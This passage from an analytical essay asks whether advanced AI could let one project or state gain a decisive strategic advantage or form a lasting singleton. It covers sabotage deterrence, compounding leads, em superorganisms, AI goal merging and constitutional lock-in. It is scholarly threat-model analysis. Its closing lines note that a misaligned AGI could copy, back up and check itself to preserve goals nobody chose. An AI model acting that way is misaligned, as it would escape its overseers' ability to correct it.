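Sabotage makes takeoff time important again. Rivals can sabotage the project in time only if they can notice it and act in less than TT + AT. Suppose they notice four months after takeoff begins and need two more months to act. If takeoff and attack together take a year, they have six months to spare. If takeoff and attack together take a month, the rivals are disabled before they notice the project. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, although IAPS would find such a breakthrough surprising because progress has been so steady.

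The trigger for sabotage is much harder to define than the trigger for nuclear retaliation. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous superintelligence might look a lot like one for a commercial product. States that act too early could start a war over a harmless system, while waiting too long would make the threat useless. A state also has much less reason to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's datacentres if it expects nuclear deterrence to survive superintelligence. MAIM is therefore most credible if states believe that superintelligence could disarm them.

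Sabotage may also only delay the leader. If a project is seven months ahead and sabotage sets it back four, it is still three months ahead, and it may retaliate against its rivals' projects. To keep the leader from getting further ahead, rivals might have to repeat the sabotage for years without setting off a larger war. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence. The leader can promise not to use superintelligence against anyone, but its rivals could not enforce that promise once it had superintelligence.

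*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much less optimistic about plans for a stable multipolar world, because it expects AI to surpass people in every intellectual domain. It favours a long-term international halt to dangerous AI development, which governments would enforce by monitoring computing power and restricting some kinds of research. A halt would require some of the same intelligence about rivals' projects as MAIM, but inspectors could gather it with the consent of the countries they inspect. A halt would also work better than a balance of threats if a superintelligence is likely to be misaligned whoever builds it, because states would then need to stop even projects that are not trying to dominate anyone.

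## Can a small lead grow until the leader dominates?

A leader that cannot disable its rivals might still outgrow them in two ways. Its AI could improve itself, as Yudkowsky and the dominance doctrine assume. This could happen inside one company's datacentres within months. Its economy could also grow much faster than any economy has so far, once machines took over physical work, including building more machines. That growth would need mines, factories and power stations, and would probably take years.

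### AI that improves AI

According to Millidge, for one project to leave the others behind, its capability must double in much less than the time separating it from its closest competitor. If capability doubles every *D* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the rival.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses estimates by Eth and Davidson that allow a rough calculation of how much a small lead could grow. Recent improvements in AI software have had about the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. If AI took over AI research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. The table applies these figures to two leads from the previous section: seven weeks (the median time a top model has stayed on top) and seven months (the average gap between Chinese and American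 models).

| Doubling time | Advantage from a seven-week lead | Advantage from a seven-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 months | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 128 times |

These are multiples of effective computing power, and 128 times the computing power does not make an AI 128 times as good at any given task. Even so, the two columns are very different. If the doubling time fell to a month, a company seven weeks behind would still be a serious competitor, but a country seven months behind might not be.

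The formula applies only if each doubling takes as long as the last one, but improvements often get harder to find. When they do, capability can keep growing while a fixed lead in time gives a smaller and smaller relative advantage. In the earlier example, where capability grows at a rate equal to its square root, a project with a one-year lead is four times as capable as its rival in its second year and only about 1.2 times as capable in its tenth. If each doubling is quicker than the last, the relative advantage from the same lead grows until something stops the process.

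Millidge leans weakly towards diminishing returns. He points to scaling laws, which show that each doubling of the resources used to train a model reduces its error by only a small amount. This is weak evidence at best, since a small fall in error can come with a large gain in what a model can do. He also expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow the process, because increasing the supply of either takes months or years.

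His argument about the length of each cycle is stronger. Yudkowsky's expectation of a burst lasting hours or weeks made more sense for an AI that could think about as fast as a processor runs, at billions of steps a second. Today's models produce a few thousand word fragments a second at most, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A project with a seven-month lead could complete one or two such cycles before its rival reached the leader's starting point. But developers can rewrite the software around a model much faster than they can train a new one, and future AIs may pick up new skills as they work. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible in these ways.

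### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Millidge's condition treats the gap between projects as given, but the gap can also shrink. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gap might be decisive even if AI progress is fairly gradual. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years would be enough at the faster speed. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project could gain a DSA in such a future.

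The historical claim is doubtful. Kokotajlo suggested that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910. One reader replied that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because Europe in 1910 could not have supplied it. The reader also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons decades ahead of its opponents' and still suffered a political defeat.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo describes a different mistake, which he found himself: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If they speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, they need less than four months, and the project would have to hoard 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead.

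He compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The first car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a DSA.

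The correction has a further implication that he did not draw. Faster progress reduces the lead, in years, that a conqueror needs, but it also reduces the lead that a given stock of secret ideas provides. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is three years at 1,000 ideas a year. If conquering the world takes that many ideas, a general speed-up gives no one an advantage. The leader has to find a large share of the new ideas and keep them secret, which is close to what Hanson said in 2008.

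Keeping ideas secret can be expensive. Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, buys fewer computers and falls behind the projects that do sell. Kokotajlo replied that investors have often funded AI companies through years of losses. But if AI made the whole economy grow very fast, last year's investors would soon be poor compared with the companies that had been selling their technology. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project, so secrecy is a more plausible strategy for a state than for a company.

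### Machines that build machines

Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a leader gets no further ahead in relative terms. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then invest its output in making more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would therefore rise as the economy grew. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI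 to speed up growth much.

His charts use a hyperbolic equation, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. In suitable units, an economy that starts at *Y*₀ has reached this size at time *t*:

*Y*(*t*) = 1/(1/*Y*₀ − *t*)

Suppose the leader starts at 1 and its rival at 0.5.

| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
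| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |

This is only an illustration, because the equation makes the leader infinitely large at *t* = 1, and a real economy would reach some limit first. Growth would matter in practice only if it became fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology might allow output to double within weeks.

Trade makes it harder for the leader to dominate. If countries trade extensively, their growth rate depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world were 15 countries of equal size that never traded with each other, the American share would rise above 90 per cent under the same equation. If those countries traded as a single bloc, the American share would fall to about 1 per cent by the time the bloc had grown 40-fold. A country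 or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks it plausible that a small lead in AI could grow until the leader dominates. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States produces 25 per cent of world output, a ratio of 1:3 to everyone else's. The share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio did, it would reach 8:3, a share of 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

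But no country makes everything it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and if the United States were cut off from them, it would lose a lot of output while it learned to replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

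A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a worrying precedent for its members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Members who expected this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the risk is smaller for a single country because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

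### How fast can the followers copy?

Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Like Yudkowsky, he notes that countries behind the leader can grow fast by importing its discoveries. He expects much of this after AGI, because human workers and existing factories are spread around the world and AI is most valuable when combined with them. For example, American AIs might tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

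To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He could imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, but thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

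Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates copying. He argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed, so they would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did. German engineers might still need months to take apart a new American robot and work out how to make it, and by then the robot would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because there would be no human researchers left to recruit. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying ought to speed up at least as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues.

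They largely agreed once they saw that they were assuming different gaps between the leader and the followers. If the followers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's, Davidson's reply is strong. If it is six months behind during a very rapid burst of progress, copying might well be too slow, and Davidson accepted this. He added that the followers could still catch up in AI if that burst ended while the physical economy had years of rapid growth ahead.

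Millidge's comparison then matters again, this time for factories and robots. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output has a six-month head start, during which nobody else grows. Its share rises to only 32 per cent if its economy doubles every year, but to 57 per cent if it doubles every three months and 96 per cent if it doubles every month. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, though he later came to think that much faster growth was more plausible. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AIs could develop tiny self-replicating machines within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

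Outgrowing the rest of the world would be even harder for a single company. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years without its government intervening. A company would be better than a country at refusing sales that help its rivals, though, because it has one management. Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company would outgrow the rest of the world.

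### Energy from the rest of the solar system

A country might also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth. Davidson suggests that a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength might be enough to claim it.

The result depends on how countries divide the new resources. If each takes a share in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 per cent of world output gets 60 per cent of the solar system and is no more dominant than before. If the first to arrive can keep the others out, it might get more than 90 per cent. Davidson does not try to settle which is more likely. Rivals would have good reason to object early, since they could foresee that whoever took everything could then dominate them.

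Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output only because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it has taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others will have only a tenth of the energy even after they copy all of its technology.

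### When a lead compounds and when it erodes

In his report, Sytsma treats this as a question of feedback between a leading bloc and a following one. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when it reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. His model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware, which, together with ordinary capital, determine the gap in income.

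When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide the outcome. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. After the initial head start is over,

d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

If λ₁ is negative, the gap in quality tends to close because knowledge spreads. If it is positive, the gap adds to its own growth because better AI speeds up AI research. λ₂ is the equivalent parameter for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much developers learn from having their AI widely used, and ρ measures how much an improvement in an AI's quality increases its use. The lead erodes if λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ. Otherwise it generally compounds.

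For example, let λ₁ and λ₂ both be −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01, which is less than λ₁λ₂ = 0.04, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though knowledge spreads just as fast as before. The logarithmic gap eventually doubles about every seven years, which would turn a twofold lead into a fourfold and then a sixteenfold one.

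A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it does not always stop the lead from growing. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and datacentres, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. Slow investment delays this process but does not necessarily stop it.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the share of simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in time.

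| Initial head start | Investment adjusts quickly | Investment adjusts slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of all the simulations, the lead was the kind that erodes. In the rest, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

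About half of the simulations in the table ended in extreme dominance, but this share depends on the range chosen for λ₁ and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a lead in AI quality feeds itself. Those simulations account for 1,942 of the 2,024 cases that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96 per cent. Roughly 78 per cent of the simulations with self-feeding progress reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who gave self-feeding progress a one in four chance would get an overall figure of about 24 per cent from the same results.

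The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess. Sytsma got it by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after followers copy the leader. If followers automated their own research soon afterwards, the true figure could be much lower. The simulations are more useful for showing which assumption matters most than for estimating how likely dominance is.

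A follower may have time to respond. In a post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a 100-fold gap took a median of about 14.5 years to develop without self-feeding progress and about 10 years with it, though some cases with it took only three. If the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before acting, a strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips, research and investment prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-feeding progress, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Starting earlier raised the success rate with self-feeding progress to about 25 per cent.

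The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances against the leader, and it measures income rather than military power. But an income gap this large would probably affect military power too. A leader 100 times as rich as its rival could spend a tenth of its income on military hardware, which would be ten times the rival's entire income. If it spent that money on missile defences instead, the rival's nuclear deterrent might not last.

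## Does a world of many powers stay divided?

If no project disables or outgrows the others in the first years after AGI, the world will start out multipolar, but it could still unite later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers several ways this might happen. A second technological breakthrough could give one power a decisive advantage, groups of like-minded AIs could keep growing until one absorbed the rest, or the powers could unite by treaty. The main reason to doubt that the world would unite is that weaker powers often join forces against whoever gets too strong.

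### Another breakthrough

If brain emulations arrive first and several states run them in large numbers, the emulations might then design machine minds far superior to their own. Whoever did this first would have a new chance at a decisive strategic advantage, so a power that had survived the first race would have to survive this one too. Molecular nanotechnology, or a weapon nobody has thought of yet, could start another.

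A later race might be harder to win. Because ems think so fast, a lead that would last years among human researchers might last only hours. With almost no lag, the result in the Lag-Attack-Defence model would depend on whether attack or defence was faster. Fast thinking would speed up both attack and defence in cyberspace, but it would do much less to speed up anything that needs missiles or factories.

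### Groups of copies that act as one

Unification could also come from competition between organisations. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member of such a superorganism would accept deletion after an hour's work if a fresh copy took its place.

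Some people might already be willing to live like this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He also suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could continue her life's projects.

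A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the others. It could test one em's loyalty exhaustively, staff an entire army or police force with copies of that em, and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. When wages are close to running costs, even a modest gain in productivity would let superorganisms outbid other ems for hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies double every few weeks, it might soon be much weaker than a country that allowed them.

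Shulman's most disturbing example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If that population were made up of self-interested individuals, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would lose only copies of the kind it deletes and replaces every day. If its economy doubled every month, it could make up the loss in a little over three months.

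Deterrence would therefore be much weaker between two superorganisms than it is between nuclear states today. A third power might help, because an attacker that had just lost nine-tenths of its strength would be an easy target.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that living things and human organisations achieve much less agreement on values at large scales than at small ones. A brain is better integrated than a family, and a firm better than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values can diverge, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of effort. If all workers are short-lived copies of one central em, it may also be hard to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An em who is good at the average task may be much worse than the best specialist at each particular task.

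Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits that Shulman described. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to grow to include a whole civilisation. His argument is convincing for businesses, which can take each other to court, but less convincing for sovereign powers at war, because no court has authority over them. War is also where a willingness to accept huge losses would matter most.

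### One mind running a whole economy

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, made a similar argument about AIs that are not copies of human brains. Large firms have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they eventually stop growing because people want different things. Managers compete for promotion, employees hide bad news, and the cost of keeping everyone in line rises faster than the number of employees. If all the workers were AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, they could ask each other for honest information, and almost all of these costs would disappear.

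Mergers between monopolies show what an economy might gain from unified control. Suppose one company makes a component for $20, and another turns it into a finished product at no further cost. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy 100 − *p* units. If each company sets its price to maximise its own profit, the component sells for $60 and the product for $80. Customers buy 20 units, and the companies make $1,200 in total. A merged company would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600, so owners and customers would be better off. Dai could see no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything, if output were all that mattered.

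Epoch AI describes another advantage of size. A developer with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of a model and can also train a better one, so its output more than doubles if prices stay the same. For example, if the better model got 20 per cent more work out of each chip, output would be 2.4 times as high.

Dai thinks a group of AGIs could grow larger than a superorganism of ems. Choosing the best em for each task would bring together many ems with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could probably specialise and still share the same values. This partly answers Hanson, as long as an AGI can learn a new job without changing its values.

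Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented that shared goals would not solve every problem of large organisations. In his experience, a big company's plan is too complex for any one employee to understand, and explaining it to everybody would take a lot of effort. Dai answered that such a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the bigger problem, but he still expected competition law to stop companies from gaining too much power. He was more worried about governments that their citizens could no longer control.

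Dai thought that competition between countries would eventually weaken such laws. If one country put its whole economy under a single AGI and pulled ahead, others would find it hard not to do the same. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed as if it might outperform theirs. He admitted that this example is also a warning about making predictions from theory.

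Shah then asked what countries are competing for, since an inefficient firm goes bankrupt but an inefficient country can survive indefinitely if nobody attacks it. Dai replied that such a country would have less and less influence over the future. Shah pointed out that this would change a government's policy only if that government looked very far ahead, and most do not. Military competition is a stronger reason to expect countries to imitate one another, and Shah agreed that it would create pressure to do so.

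Economies of scale are not enough on their own to produce a singleton. If the United States and China each put its economy under its own AGI, both would become more efficient, but there would still be two powers. Economies of scale would help one of them dominate only if it was already larger, had much better AI or reorganised much sooner.

### Why rivals might merge, and why they might fight instead

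The remaining powers could also unite by agreement. Bostrom thought a treaty could prevent wars and arms races and let the powers divide the resources of space in an orderly way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used Fearon's account of war to justify leaving bargaining out of their model. That account also helps explain why a treaty is attractive and why it might fail.

Suppose two powers, A and B, are competing for resources worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than a war.

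They might still fight because they disagree about their chances. If A thinks it has an 85 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 75, while B will offer at most 70. A could show B the secret weapon that makes it confident, but then B might find a way to counter it. B also knows that A could be bluffing.

Shifts in power cause a different problem. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year. A will then be able to demand at least 80, leaving B with 20 or less. B can expect 30 from fighting now, so it attacks unless A can guarantee not to use its future strength to change the deal. A would like to promise this, because a peaceful division could leave it with up to 70 and a war now would leave it with only 50, but nobody could enforce the promise.

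AIs might solve this problem by merging. A and B could build a new AI that gives A's goals 60 per cent of the weight and B's 40 per cent, hand it all their resources, and shut themselves down. A's future strength would not matter because A would no longer exist. Dai had suggested in an earlier post that AGIs might cooperate by merging their goals in a similar way. Millidge thinks the obvious deal is for AIs to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. But if the AIs kept their own weapons, this deal would leave the world divided among several powers at peace.

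Before agreeing to a merger, each side would need to verify that the new AI really had the agreed goals, that the other side had given up everything it controlled, and that it had not hidden a copy of its old AI, which is much easier to hide than a tank. Merging would remove the problem of broken promises, but each side would still have reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share.

Inspectors for a treaty between states would have to detect cheating early enough for the others to stop it, without giving away secrets that would help an enemy attack. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side's superorganism. The teams would run inside an open-source program that prevented tampering, and each member could independently warn the world about a violation. Their messages would be short and public so that the inspectors could not hide codes in them. The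 program would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing any military secrets they had learned. Shulman thought that enough superorganisms could join such a system to form a global singleton.

This is a clever way to deal with secrets, but inspectors can only report a violation. As under the Baruch Plan, the treaty would create a singleton only if someone could also punish a member that no longer wanted to comply.

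States may find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will win. A state with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything might well prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share. If the value it gets rises with the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth √20 ≈ 4.5, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. Once one state has won, it has much less reason to share. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that need work in advance. But an early agreement still has to bind the eventual winner, so the problem of enforcement remains.

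If agreement fails, someone might try to unite the world by force. Bostrom warned in his 2005 note that this could be costly and risky in a multipolar world where opponents still have significant power.

### Coalitions against the leader

Millidge compares the competition between AIs to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build empires. A larger empire has more land, people and science, which help it grow larger still. The leading player eventually becomes unstoppable against computer-controlled opponents, but human opponents usually form an alliance. They can see what will happen if they do nothing, and the leader cannot beat them all at once. In Millidge's experience, the alliances usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength.

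He expects something similar among AGIs that emerge at about the same time, and thinks the result could last indefinitely. He admits that alliances form more easily in games than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning. He suggests that coalitions became the main obstacle to world domination only in the 17th and 18th centuries, and that before then empires had more trouble holding themselves together.

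Coalitions against a strong power have both succeeded and failed. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and several collapsed before the allies defeated Napoleon. In ancient China, the state of Qin broke up its rivals' alliances, partly by making separate deals with their members, and conquered the last six rival states between 230 and 221 BC. A leader with 40 per cent of the world's power cannot beat three rivals with 20 per cent each if they stay together. If it persuades one of them to change sides, the balance becomes 60 to 40 in its favour. The one that switches should worry about what happens to it afterwards, but it may be too frightened or greedy to refuse.

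Millidge makes an exception for extremely fast growth. Suppose the leader starts with 30 per cent of the world's resources and its rivals hold the rest. The table shows how long the rivals have before the leader outgrows them all combined.

| Leader's resources double every | Rivals' resources double every | Leader outgrows them all after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 12 months | 24 months | 29 months |
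| 1 month | 2 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 1.3 months |

Governments might be able to form an alliance and act within two and a half years, but probably not within ten weeks, unless they had agreed on a plan beforehand or let AIs negotiate for them. To keep up, the rivals need to share technology before the gap opens. They must also be willing to use their combined strength, since forming an alliance will not by itself slow the leader's growth.

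Easy coordination helps a coalition as well as a leader. Several weaker AI developers could pool their chips to train one model, which would give them the same advantages of scale as the leader. But the more closely they worked together, the more they would resemble a single power. A coalition formed to keep the world multipolar could leave only two powers, which could later fight or merge.

Millidge now seems less sure that many powers will last. In a September 2026 post that he calls wildly speculative, he writes that AIs can communicate and coordinate much more easily than people can, and that this seems to lead towards a "supermind" and perhaps a singleton. In January he had used the same ease of coordination to explain why a leading AI could keep growing, but he expected its rivals to contain it. If the rivals can combine into one mind as easily as the leader can expand, it may be hard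 to distinguish containment from unification.

### Three hundred states and a failed forecast

Matolcsi's 2026 argument that a lasting standoff is unlikely led to a dispute about history. One participant argued that the long-term trend is towards unipolarity. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states. The same territory now has about seven, and nearly all belong to the European Union and NATO.

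Others doubted that history shows this. One cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that unipolar outcomes may seem natural only because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Another argument was that balances between many competitors have been very durable, both among states since the Peace of Westphalia and among plankton, where many species coexist on the same few resources.

The German example is a weak guide to the whole world. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The number of states that can resist all the others matters more here, and it has also risen. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine have them today. Small states in central Europe merged or fell to their neighbours, but no great power has come close to absorbing the others since 1945.

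In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000, unless something quite unforeseen happened, either the world would have a single government or war would have killed most or all of humanity. A reader asked why Russell's forecast had failed and why Matolcsi's should do any better.

One defender of Russell thought the forecast had not been so bad. He put Russell's confidence at perhaps 90 per cent and the real chance of a nuclear war or something close to a world government at about 50 per cent. He thought Russell had seen technology accelerate throughout his life and did not foresee the slowdown. No country developed a reliable way to intercept long-range missiles, so the nuclear standoff continued. AI could end the slowdown and make Russell's prediction come true.

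The reader objected that economists usually date the slowdown from the 1970s, and that nuclear bombs became far more powerful after 1951. Russell's argument did not depend on new technology. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a considerable stock of bombs, but the Soviet Union built that stock and the war did not happen. The reader suggested that deterrence worked because nuclear weapons are so hard to defend against, and because the superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences. Russell's defender conceded much of this, and added that politicians had gradually stopped believing they could win a nuclear war.

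A third participant said Russell would have been right if he had predicted American dominance instead of a world government. Matolcsi disagreed, because in 2000 the United States could not have stopped a Chinese AI project by force without risking a nuclear war, possibly with Russia as well.

Russell's failure should make us more doubtful about forecasts of this kind. The century ended with neither a nuclear war nor a world government, which was five times as likely if the chance of one or the other by 2000 was 50 per cent than if it was 90 per cent. Russell also reasoned much as Matolcsi does, by listing the ways a standoff could end and treating its continuation as very unlikely, but the standoff continued. The best reason to expect a different result this time is that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence, which no technology did in the half-century after Russell wrote.

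### What states have agreed so far

Unification by treaty is still a very distant prospect. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange is due by November.

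An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it does not let inspectors into datacentres or limit what either side may build. Within days of the summit, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

Nuclear diplomacy also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign a treaty letting inspectors into each other's missile sites until 1987. They had 24 years to work this out because neither side found a way to disarm the other in the meantime.

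## Would a singleton last?

Even if the powers united, or one of them defeated the rest, the world could divide again. The argument that a singleton becomes more likely over time depends on the assumption that singletons never break up. Suppose that in each century a multipolar world has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of breaking up. In the very long run, the world would be a singleton about five-sixths of the time. If singletons broke up as easily as they formed, the world would be a singleton only half the time.

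Bostrom thinks a singleton might stay stable forever if security technologies let it prevent internal challenges, but he does not explain how those who run it would stay committed to its goals for thousands of years. Later work on lock-in tries to explain this.

### Keeping a goal fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the technical case in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They define a feature of civilisation as locked in when its long-run form goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain. The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever and describes four things it could do.

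| Step | Danger it addresses | What the step assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution | Officials who stop believing in it | The makers can align an AGI and check that they have succeeded |
| Let this AGI run the country, or make all military and police AIs obey the constitution | Coups and revolts | Surveillance finds any disloyal force before it can fight |
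| Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places | Accidents and sabotage | No single event or attacker can reach every copy |
| Reload the original AGI to check the AIs now in charge | Gradual drift | The original can understand AIs that have learned far more than it has |

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

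The third step is the easiest to defend. A computer can copy a file exactly and correct errors as they appear, whereas parents cannot copy their convictions into their children. Suppose an AGI's weights take up a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would contain about a million errors after one year. With seven copies, a computer could compare them every year and restore each bit to the majority value. This would fail only if at least four copies of the same bit flipped in the same year. Across all trillion bits, that would happen on average about once in 29 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe.

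This assumes that errors in different copies are independent. A bug in the program that compares the copies could damage all seven at once, and so could a saboteur who controlled that program.

The first step is much more doubtful, since nobody knows how to align an AGI reliably. But a misaligned AGI could also copy itself, back itself up and check its successors in the same way, and so might permanently preserve goals that nobody chose.

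### How past regimes ended

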